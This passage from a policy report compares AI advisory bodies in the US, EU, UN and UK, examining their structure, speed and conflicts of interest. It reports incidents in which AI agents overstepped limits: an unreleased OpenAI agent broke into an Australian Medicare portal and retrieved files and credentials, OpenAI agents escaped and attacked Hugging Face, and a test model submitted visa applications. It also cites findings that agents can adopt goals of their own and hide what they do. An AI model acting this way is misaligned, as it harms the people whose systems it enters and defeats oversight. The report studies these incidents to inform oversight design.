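In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security to create an AI Safety and Security Board. The department announced 22 members on 26 April 2024, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. The secretary of homeland security, Alejandro Mayorkas, chose the members and chaired the board.

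The board was better suited to agreeing on responsibilities than to assessing evidence about a model. A chief executive can commit the company to action, which an engineer on a technical panel cannot, but is less likely to have run the tests and will have little time to read other people's results.

The main product of the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board was a framework of voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies, and the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. The department consulted the board and published the framework under its own name on 14 November 2024, 202 days after announcing the board's members. Because the secretary both chaired the board and published the framework, outsiders could not compare independent advice with an official's reply, as they could with the Defense Innovation Board's principles.

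The board had no public tier, and the law under which the department created it lets the secretary exempt such bodies from FACA. It also had no statute of its own to protect it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The department's acting secretary ended all memberships of its advisory committees the same day, so the board lasted less than nine months.

### Who belongs to the Super Intelligence Force

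On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which takes its name from his preferred term for AI. Early reports gave different lists of members. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) listed four officials: Clayton, who chairs the group; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) added Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

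The longest list comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It adds the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and two White House officials, Susie Wiles and Richard Walters. It also names David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as "external participants". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* uses the same description, citing the reported charter.

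These lists are consistent, because the shorter ones name only the leaders or a few prominent members. Everyone described as a member is a federal official. Sacks and Rice probably take part in the Force without being members.

The distinction matters legally because FACA exempts groups whose members are all federal officials. In *In re Cheney* (2005), a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders who take part in meetings count as members only if they have a vote, or a veto if the group decides by consensus. Neither Hindustan Times article describes Sacks or Rice as having a vote or a veto. If they have neither, the Force can probably meet in private, however much they influence it.

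A challenger would need evidence that one of them could block a decision, which would be hard to get without the minutes. It is unclear whether Clayton could use the exemption for intelligence committees as another defence, because the President created the Force and its subject extends well beyond intelligence.

Outsiders have a much larger role on a Pentagon panel, Project Meridian. Hegseth commissioned the project, a study of future weapons and technologies, on 30 September 2026 and gave it 120 days. According to MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance*, he named Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich as co-directors. Michael, a vice-chair of the Force, leads the project for the Pentagon.

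Three campaign groups, CREW, Public Citizen and POGO, sued on 2 November. Their *Complaint* (2026) argues that the project is a FACA committee and alleges that the Pentagon has met behind closed doors with members who have large financial interests in the project's recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the complaint also alleges that the Pentagon filed no charter and published no notice of meetings. The Pentagon declined to comment. MITRE, a government-funded non-profit research organisation, runs the study, so the Pentagon may argue that it does not manage the group. The plaintiffs want the court to stop the project from advising anyone until it complies with FACA. The project's report is due on 28 January 2027, so even a successful claim could come too late to open the discussions to the public.

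### What the Force did in its first two months

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that this started its 120-day working period, which would end on 12 February 2027. The Force can extend the period if necessary.

According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the meeting led to plans for the Force to commission a report on risks, set up a way for labs to warn the government of breaches and hacks, and create a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. Members did not discuss new laws or rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael would build the warning system, while Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would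 run a working group on the voluntary safety accord that AI companies had signed in September.

The Force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Stan reported that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But no new legal requirement backed the warning. The Force's charter reportedly includes considering whether labs should have a legal duty to report such incidents.

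The Force met again on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and that members discussed how to let banks, energy companies and similar firms report attacks without fear of legal consequences. AI companies had often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. This work could matter a good deal for any future advisory body, because a panel cannot advise on incidents that nobody has reported.

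On 3 December, 49 days after the first meeting, members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controlling its models by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

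This was quick by the standards of advisory bodies. But the companies had already accepted outside auditors in the September accord, so the Force was setting dates for existing promises rather than settling a disputed technical question. It was also coordinating government policy, and its senior officials could negotiate directly. Its speed is therefore weak evidence about how fast a group of outside experts could work.

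The same White House statement made one technical judgment, repeating the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters did not report any supporting analysis or who carried it out. The assessment may well be correct, but a cryptographer outside the government would have no analysis to check.

### The advisers who write the risk report

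The Force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to write its report on risks. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what the White House calls "model control and accountability". The Force consists of officials, but much of its expert advice will come from PCAST, whose members are mostly from outside government.

*Trump recruits tech titans for AI advisory council* reported that the White House had named 13 of a planned 24 members, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Three of the six companies that met the Force in December therefore have a chief executive or founder on the council, which will advise on how to control their models.

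Sacks co-chairs PCAST, which writes the report, and can help to interpret it as an external participant in the Force. Having him in both roles could save time, because he can explain what the council meant. It also weakens the check that officials would provide if they read the advice without him present.

PCAST is an advisory committee under FACA, so it has to deliberate on its report in public, even though the Force can meet in private. If a small group of members drafts the report and the full council then debates it, the advice will pass through two tiers before it reaches the officials. Because PCAST advises the President, he would have to respond to Congress about any public report it submitted to him. The Force's own report goes to Trump and Wiles, with no similar guarantee of a response.

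The council has less than 120 days if its report is to inform the Force's, whereas the particle physics panel took 401 days for its ten-year plan. It will help that the council's members are already in place, but few of the prominent ones are likely to have time for detailed technical work. Staff or outside specialists may write most of the text, and the public would need to know who they were.

Independent evidence for the report may also be hard to get. The government's model testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the successor to the AI Safety Institute that NAIAC advised in 2024. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

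Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Either way, assessment inside the government can protect a company's confidential data better than an outside panel can, because the company's competitors do not take part. But when the centre stops publishing, outsiders lose most of their means of checking it.

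### Panels outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts independent experts and interested parties in separate bodies, a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum. The European Commission appoints the members of both. The panel has 60 places. Its members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems and must publish a declaration of their interests. The forum includes industry, start-ups, universities and campaign groups. It meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report.

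The Scientific Panel has an unusual power for an advisory body. Under Article 90 of the act, if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models. The alert must give reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company if the panel needs it for its work.

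These powers address two weaknesses of American panels. The experts don't have to wait for an official to ask a question, and they have a way to get a company's evidence without having its employees on the panel. But the experts rely on the Commission to use its powers. Excluding company employees also means the panel's members may not know what to ask for.

The panel does not send its drafts to the forum, and the forum cannot amend or reject the panel's alerts. This saves time in an emergency, but it means industry and campaign groups do not debate the panel's technical advice before the Commission receives it.

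The International AI Safety Report summarises research and does not recommend particular policies. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and a team of specialists writes the text. About 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide the final text. Outside reviewers have included company staff.

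The writers produced an interim report in May 2024, about six months after the summit, and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. An annual report cannot keep up with individual model releases, but it can give governments a common account of the evidence. The specialists decide what to do with the wider group's comments, which reverses the usual order of authority in a two-tier structure.

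The United Nations General Assembly created its own scientific panel by resolution in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they are to write a summary of the evidence that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The resolution also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the panel's work, and scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

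The UN's scientific panel on AI writes a report, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments receive the finished report and do not vote on the text, which protects the scientists from diplomats who would like to soften a finding. However, if public discussion reveals an error, it cannot be corrected until the next report.

### How the panels compare

The table counts time from the panel's first meeting or appointment where that date is clear, and otherwise from the decision to create it.

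| Body | Size and appointment | Lab staff | Tiers | Time to first output | Published work and official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NAIAC** (law of 2021, first met in 2022) | 25; Commerce Department | Anthropic, Google and others | Working groups under a public committee; a public subcommittee on law enforcement | 12 months to a report, 15 to a labelled recommendation | Advice, agendas and some recordings; no formal reply to the safety advice in the document or on its web page |
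| **Homeland Security board** (2024) | 22; secretary of homeland security | Chief executives of several labs | One private board | 202 days | The department published a voluntary framework as its own |
| **Super Intelligence Force** (2026) | At least nine named officials; the President | None named as members | Officials, with expert advice from PCAST | 49 days to dates agreed with companies; report due in February 2027 | White House summaries of meetings |
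| **PCAST risk report** (commissioned in 2026) | 13 initial members of a planned 24; the President | Heads or founders of Meta, Google and Nvidia | Public council, which may use private subgroups | Commissioned in October 2026 | FACA requires public deliberation |
| **EU Scientific Panel** (law of 2024) | 60; European Commission | Barred | One expert panel, beside a separate forum | No fixed schedule | Members' interests; the Commission may act on alerts |
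| **EU Advisory Forum** (law of 2024) | Interested groups; European Commission | Industry has seats | May create subgroups | Annual report | Annual report; no duty to follow its advice |
| **International AI Safety Report** (2023) | Chair, writers and nominees of about 30 countries | Among outside reviewers | Writers consult the nominees and keep the final say | About six months | Full reports; no recommendations to accept or reject |
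| **UN scientific panel** (2025) | 40; General Assembly | No more than two members per employer | Scientists inform a dialogue between governments | First dialogue planned about ten months after the resolution | Annual summary, which governments discuss |

NAIAC is the only body in the table that clearly used a private working group under a parent committee that met in public. PCAST could do the same with its risk report. The EU and the UN separate technical work from wider discussion, but the wider group does not adopt the experts' text. The Homeland Security board and the Force combined advice with official decision-making, which made it easier to get commitments from companies but harder for outsiders to tell what any adviser had recommended.

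The record therefore contains almost no direct evidence on whether review by a public parent committee improves a working group's private draft on AI safety. Even the NAIAC case is incomplete without the working group's draft.

### Why influence is hard to observe

A panel's advice may match a later policy without having caused it. In November 2023 NAIAC recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents involving AI. Three years later, Michael was building one. He or his staff may have read the recommendation. But in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which would have given any official a reason to want such a system. Others had also proposed incident reporting. To show that NAIAC influenced the policy, a researcher would need an official's testimony or an early draft that drew on the panel's advice.

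Some advice endorses what a government has already decided. In November 2023, NAIAC published a statement supporting Biden's executive order on AI, which he had already signed. Such endorsements can help officials who want to carry out a policy, but counting them as accepted advice would overstate the committee's influence.

A lack of visible action is also ambiguous. The AI Safety Institute has changed its name twice since NAIAC advised it, and neither new name includes the word "safety", so NAIAC's broad idea of safety probably did not have a lasting effect on the centre's public identity. It could still have affected which tests the staff ran in 2024, before the change of government, but the centre's recent silence makes that harder to find out.

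Private discussions can have effects that leave no record. A chief executive on the Homeland Security board might have changed their company's testing after another member criticised it, or persuaded the secretary to drop a proposal before anyone wrote it down. The influence would run in opposite directions, but the published framework would look the same in both cases. Researchers could at least learn more about the effect of formal advice if agencies had to reply to each recommendation by a fixed date.

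## When the experts work for the companies under review

The EU bars AI company employees from its Scientific Panel, while the US Homeland Security board gave seats to several labs' chief executives. Governments disagree about how much influence to give people in the industry, who know frontier models best.

### Why the labs know more than anyone else

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a university can normally afford, so few people outside the companies have done it. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) cites the UN panel's evidence that computing power, data and engineering talent are concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries". Those firms can also offer researchers salaries and shares that public bodies struggle to match. Members of the UN panel receive no compensation for their advisory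 work, according to a summary of a UN briefing on Citizen Portal.

Companies' published test results also leave gaps. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. When labs let outsiders see more, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence what the outsiders examine, when, and what they publish.

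*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that some evaluators have had very little time to do their work. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their labs with privileges like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that publishing the findings has already caused tensions.

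### The Medicare portal

Outsiders are at the greatest disadvantage with an unreleased model, because they may not know it exists. In June 2026 an unreleased model broke into an Australian government website.

While training and testing an experimental agent without the full safeguards of its public products, OpenAI asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

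A minister later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
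| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

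Apparently nobody noticed the breach for most of the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days while the Australian government did not. The government took another nine days to tell its own leaders. Albanese also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Australia depended on OpenAI partly because its own monitoring had failed.

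If Australia had asked a panel of independent experts in late August whether AI agents had broken into any government websites, the panel would have found no public information about this breach. An OpenAI employee on the panel might have known about it, but would probably have needed the company's permission to say so.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the government received formal notice of the breach, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story reposted on HeadTopics. The government did not learn of the breach any sooner through this meeting, but Altman may not have known about it himself.

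OpenAI's first account also turned out to be wrong on one point. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence of the agent accessing credentials, such as passwords. In its public statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, but an official who relied on the email would have underestimated the breach.

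In that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its response as well as for the breach. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

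### Four kinds of tie

An expert's most obvious tie to a lab is a job there or shares in it. An employee depends on the lab for her salary, and any shares she owns may lose value if her advice delays a release. An agency can at least verify these ties, because employers and shareholdings are on record.

Research funding is a less direct tie. A professor may take no money from a company personally but rely on it for grants, computing power or early access to models. If she offends the company, her students may lose their funding. The money can also come through a third party, such as a donor who supports her institute and has a stake in the company.

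Hopes of a future job are harder to detect. A young specialist may have no connection to any lab and still avoid criticising the companies most likely to hire her. She has nothing to declare, and may not notice that she is holding back.

People who trained in the same departments and read the same research may make the same assumptions about which risks matter, even when money and ambition play no part. Salvaggio (2026) makes a complaint of this kind in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, arguing that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that policies based on it will obscure their responsibility. That wording might suit AI companies, but it also resembles earlier OECD and EU definitions, so a financial tie is not needed to explain it.

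If a shared outlook counted as a conflict of interest, almost every expert would have a conflict. An agency can deal with shared outlooks better by appointing people who disagree with one another.

### Chief executives on the Homeland Security board

The Homeland Security board included the heads of Delta Air Lines and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman as well as the labs' chief executives, TRT World reported. The department wanted advice on using AI safely in essential services. It had good reason to consult the companies that build AI and run those services, because they would have to carry out much of that advice.

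The objection is that the executives were helping to decide what the government should expect of their own companies. The resulting framework was voluntary, which AI companies would probably have preferred. But the department had no general power to regulate AI developers, so it might well have published a voluntary framework whoever sat on the board.

A similar dispute arose in July 2026 over the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN and its telecommunications agency convened. Its members include Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who previously served on NAIAC. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, called the commission "full of Big Tech executives". The presidents of Rwanda and Estonia are also members.

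### Company staff and donors at the UN panel

The UN's scientific panel includes Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said all members would serve "in their personal capacity independent of any government, company, or institution", according to Malay Mail. Barral therefore does not speak for Google on the panel, though the company still pays her.

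The UN also relies on disclosure for its AI panel. Members must declare all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, and that the resolution creating it did not set out how to define the panel's rules of procedure. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, a meeting of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest.

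In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the report did not declare individual members' interests. The report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund), but not how much each had given or on what conditions. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture".

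They also pointed out that the panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems and then relied heavily on developers' evidence. For example, flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* traces the report's claims about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic web pages and a post by a partner in Anthropic's own project. Any panel without independent access to Mythos might have had to rely on such sources, whoever employed its members.

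The panel has since severely criticised OpenAI. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's brief on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The panel concluded that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. This is some evidence that company staff do not control the panel, but it is not conclusive. Google competes with OpenAI and might not mind the criticism, although the concerns about training methods apply to other labs too.

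Four days later, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. His headline presents the UN's answer as an acknowledgement of "conflicts". The UN's published rules require members to declare their conflicts, which suggests that it expects some members to have them. Acknowledging conflicts is therefore not the same as admitting that they affected the findings.

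How much a shared donor matters depends on details missing from the UN's public account of its rules. A donor who still owns part of a lab has more to gain from a favourable report than one who gave the lab a grant years ago. The tie also matters more if the member's institute could not survive without the donor's money. Published declarations would let outsiders judge this.

Critics have also raised concerns about governments' influence. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine warned that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

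### Yoshua Bengio's several roles

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, also has several links to the British government. Kahl (2026) examined these links in *One Expert, Many Seats*, using a contract notice and two ministerial answers in the House of Lords.

In April 2025 the government announced that it would give Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of the safety report. There was a practical case for this, since the report needed writers and researchers who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. Officials assessed the contract for conflicts of interest, as the law requires. When a member of the Lords asked to see the assessment or a summary, the minister replied that the law required the government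 only to confirm that the assessment existed.

In July 2025 Bengio joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute with money from government, industry and philanthropy. By February 2026 the fund was supporting 60 projects, one of which Bengio leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government later told the Lords that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 over 21 months, and that the advisory board had "no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions".

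That answer addresses the most serious suspicion, that Bengio helped to award the grant to his own organisation, but not what interests board members had declared or whether anyone had withdrawn from a discussion. Board members could also have influenced the fund's priorities. The first call for applications came out on the day the government announced the board, so they could have shaped that call only if officials had consulted them beforehand.

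Kahl describes these as questions for the institutions, "not allegations against the scientist". The government had openly announced the LawZero project and named Bengio as its founder. Any bias might be the opposite of a lab employee's, since a researcher with AI safety grants could benefit from governments worrying more about AI safety. But Bengio had warned publicly about advanced AI long before this grant, so the money cannot explain why he first took that view.

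Kahl is mainly concerned that each institution checks only its own decision. Officials can properly assess the Mila contract, and others the LawZero grant, without anyone considering how the two fit with Bengio's advisory roles.

### Whether to give lab staff a seat

The best argument for including lab staff is that they can correct mistakes. An independent expert may read a low score as proof that a model is harmless, when an engineer who ran the test knows that a software fault stopped it halfway. Lab staff also learn about developments before outsiders do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an industry advisory council for the UN panel partly for this reason.

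Supporters also argue that companies will cooperate more if they are represented. After the Medicare breach, Marles defended engagement by arguing that Australia could not run away from the technology. But there is little evidence that giving a company a seat makes it more open. OpenAI had been on the Homeland Security board in 2024 and still took 29 days to tell Australia about the breach.

Critics worry more about what a panel never discusses than about a single biased vote. A lab employee who helps plan the panel's work can steer it towards a distant risk and away from an embarrassing recent failure. She can also fail to mention something, and her colleagues may have no way of finding out.

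A panel can lose the public's trust even if its members do nothing wrong. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which applies to a network of science academies, warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report by a fully competent panel. An official may then be unable to use good advice because too few people believe it.

The arguments for including lab staff are mostly that they can supply and check facts, which does not require a vote or a say in the agenda. A government can therefore get many of the benefits by questioning them thoroughly and leaving the agenda and conclusions to others. This works less well when the independent members do not know enough to ask the right questions.

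### Limiting what people with ties can do

A panel can hear lab staff as witnesses without giving them a vote, as NAIAC did for its safety advice. But a company may send its best speaker instead of the engineer who ran the tests, and witnesses can't correct errors in a draft they don't see. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. A panel could do the same and publish the corrections, though this would take some extra time.

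The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a compromise: the UN panel would allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. These experts could help with the draft, but a limit of three means little unless the group is much larger than that.

Recusal by topic keeps an expert on the panel but removes her from discussions where she has a conflict. It works well when a question affects only one company, which is unusual in AI. Suppose a panel of 12 has one member from each of six labs and must assess a model made by one of them. If only that lab's employee withdraws, five employees of its competitors remain. They might welcome a harsh verdict on a rival, or resist one because it could set a precedent for their own models. They would also see the rival's confidential results. If all six withdraw, the panel loses half its members and much of its knowledge. The particle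 physics panel's rule, which let conflicted members state facts but not opinions, would preserve some of that knowledge.

An equity ban would make members sell their shares in the companies they advise on. This would remove one direct financial reward for a favourable report, but not the influence of a salary or a research grant. It would also exclude many lab employees, who often receive part of their pay in shares and may not be able to sell them quickly if the company is private. The ban would need an exception for small indirect holdings, since many people with an ordinary pension hold some Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia shares through it.

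A cooling-off period makes people wait between working for a lab and advising on it. A wait before appointment gives old loyalties time to weaken, but it also makes an expert's knowledge less current. At the recent median rate, the leading model would change three or four times during even a six-month wait.

A cooling-off period after an appointment gives members less reason to please a future employer. It lets them keep their knowledge current while they serve, but it could put off recruits, since few specialists would agree to stay out of the industry for a year in return for a part-time, perhaps unpaid, advisory role. The government could pay them during that year, or bar them only from companies whose models they had reviewed.

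### Publishing ties and disagreements

A public register of interests lets outsiders look for conflicts that the agency missed or ignored. It should give amounts and dates, and include grants to a member's institute as well as payments to the member. It would also help with the problem Kahl describes, because each institution could see an expert's other roles before appointing her.

The register should cover everyone who writes the advice. The UN climate panel's conflict-of-interest policy (IPCC, 2024) covers its leaders, authors and review editors, and the professional staff of the units that support them. An AI panel would need similarly broad coverage if its busy members left the drafting to staff.

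Registers take time to maintain, and some experts will refuse to publish their finances. A register also cannot list a job that someone hopes to get. In the experiments on disclosure, declaring a conflict made some advisers exaggerate more. A register is therefore most useful if the agency uses it to decide who may take part.

Published dissents can show readers disagreements that a unanimous report would leave out. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel for presenting a broad consensus and noting only that "no member endorses every point". A member who thinks her colleagues have played down a risk could instead explain why in her own paragraph.

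Panel members who hope for a job at a lab may be reluctant to sign a dissent that criticises it. The panel could publish dissents without names, but readers could not then check the dissenters' interests. Even a signed dissent will not reveal a failed test if the only panel member who knows about it works for the lab.

### Rules proposed for AI auditors

Auditors face similar conflicts, and proposals for regulating them are more detailed. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors of frontier labs to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a cooling-off period for anyone moving between a lab and an audit role, in either direction. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

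Much of this would suit an advisory panel. Letting a company pick its own representative is similar to letting it shop for an auditor, so the agency should choose the representative. For example, it could ask for the person who ran a particular test instead of accepting a spokesman.

Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the people who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out by putting a fund between them. This matters less for advisory body members, since a lab does not normally pay them for their advice, than for academics who depend on industry grants. A similar fund could support academic research on frontier models, although someone would still have to decide who received the money.

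Both papers have contributors with a stake in the subject. Contributors to the auditing paper include Bengio, staff of METR and Apollo Research, which assess frontier models, and staff of an AI insurance company. These organisations could benefit from greater demand for audits, but the paper lists the contributors' employers, so readers can take that into account.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, a California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations seek official recognition as independent verifiers if they can show expertise and independence. The law does not require companies to use them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An advisory panel could use the audit results without having the auditors as members, but an annual audit may be out of date by the time the panel needs it. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a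 system can make some findings misleading within days or weeks.

### Getting the facts without lab staff on the panel

A legal duty to hand over data would reduce a panel's reliance on company employees. In a review after the Medicare breach, Australian officials recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted this and the review's 17 other recommendations on 10 November 2026, but did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It will also consider requiring companies to allow independent assessments of their models, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

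The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of documenting the Medicare breach, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. To shorten the rest of the delay, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents, or the government would have to detect intrusions itself.

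Such a law takes time to pass and is difficult to enforce against a foreign company. Strict penalties could also make companies search less carefully for problems they would have to report. Australia may reduce that risk, since companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. Officials also need people who can interpret the data and somewhere secure to keep it.

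A government can employ such experts itself. Its own testers can examine a model in confidence and then brief the advisory panel. They can also repeat a company's test to see whether they get the same result. This is expensive, and a company may still decide which version of the model to provide and how long the testers have to test it.

Many of the best candidates for the government's testing jobs work for frontier labs, and they may bring shares, friendships and the hope of returning to a better-paid job. Testers should therefore follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as outside advisers, including registers of interests, recusals, and cooling-off periods both when they join from a lab and when they leave for one. Otherwise the government will have moved the conflicts from the panel to its own staff, where the public is less likely to see them.

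Officials can hold several roles too. Jade Leung was the prime minister's adviser on AI while serving as chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. In September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both full-time posts, become the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). None of these roles ties her to a frontier lab. But when one person both oversees tests and advises on how to respond to the results, ministers may need someone else to check those results.

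## Proposed designs, tested on one urgent question

Most published designs for AI advisory bodies focus on who chooses the advisers, who pays them and who may change their text. They are much less useful to an official who needs an answer within a month.

### A council of states above a committee of experts

Before the UN settled on the form of its scientific panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a three-level body in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. An advisory council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years, would approve the experts and the annual report. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would write the report. Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each would supply the report's material on AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its uses in meeting the UN's development goals.

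The council exists because governments are more likely to act on a report they helped approve. But a body that needs every government's agreement is slow, so the proposal lets any state add a footnote of dissent and requires a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording. If all 40 states voted, a change would need 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. But the finished report also needs two-thirds approval, so 14 states could block the entire report.

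Former employees of governments and companies could join the expert committee, but nobody who currently works for one or earns large consulting fees from one could. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, who would hold at most a fifth of its seats. But the groups would decide by consensus, so a single member could hold up a text. Morse and colleagues partly address this by asking the groups to set out every credible position instead of forcing agreement on one.

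The proposal would also let a working group publish a special report on an urgent question as a preliminary draft once its own members had approved it, and finalise it after consulting the expert committee. This is useful because the public would get the findings before the slower review. But the groups would depend on what companies chose to share, and an industry council that might meet only three times a year is a poor way to get test results for a model due out next month.

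Governments do not vote on the findings of the panel that the General Assembly eventually created. This removes the risk that 14 states could block a report, but it also removes the approval that was supposed to make governments take the report seriously.

### A small body that judges companies' answers

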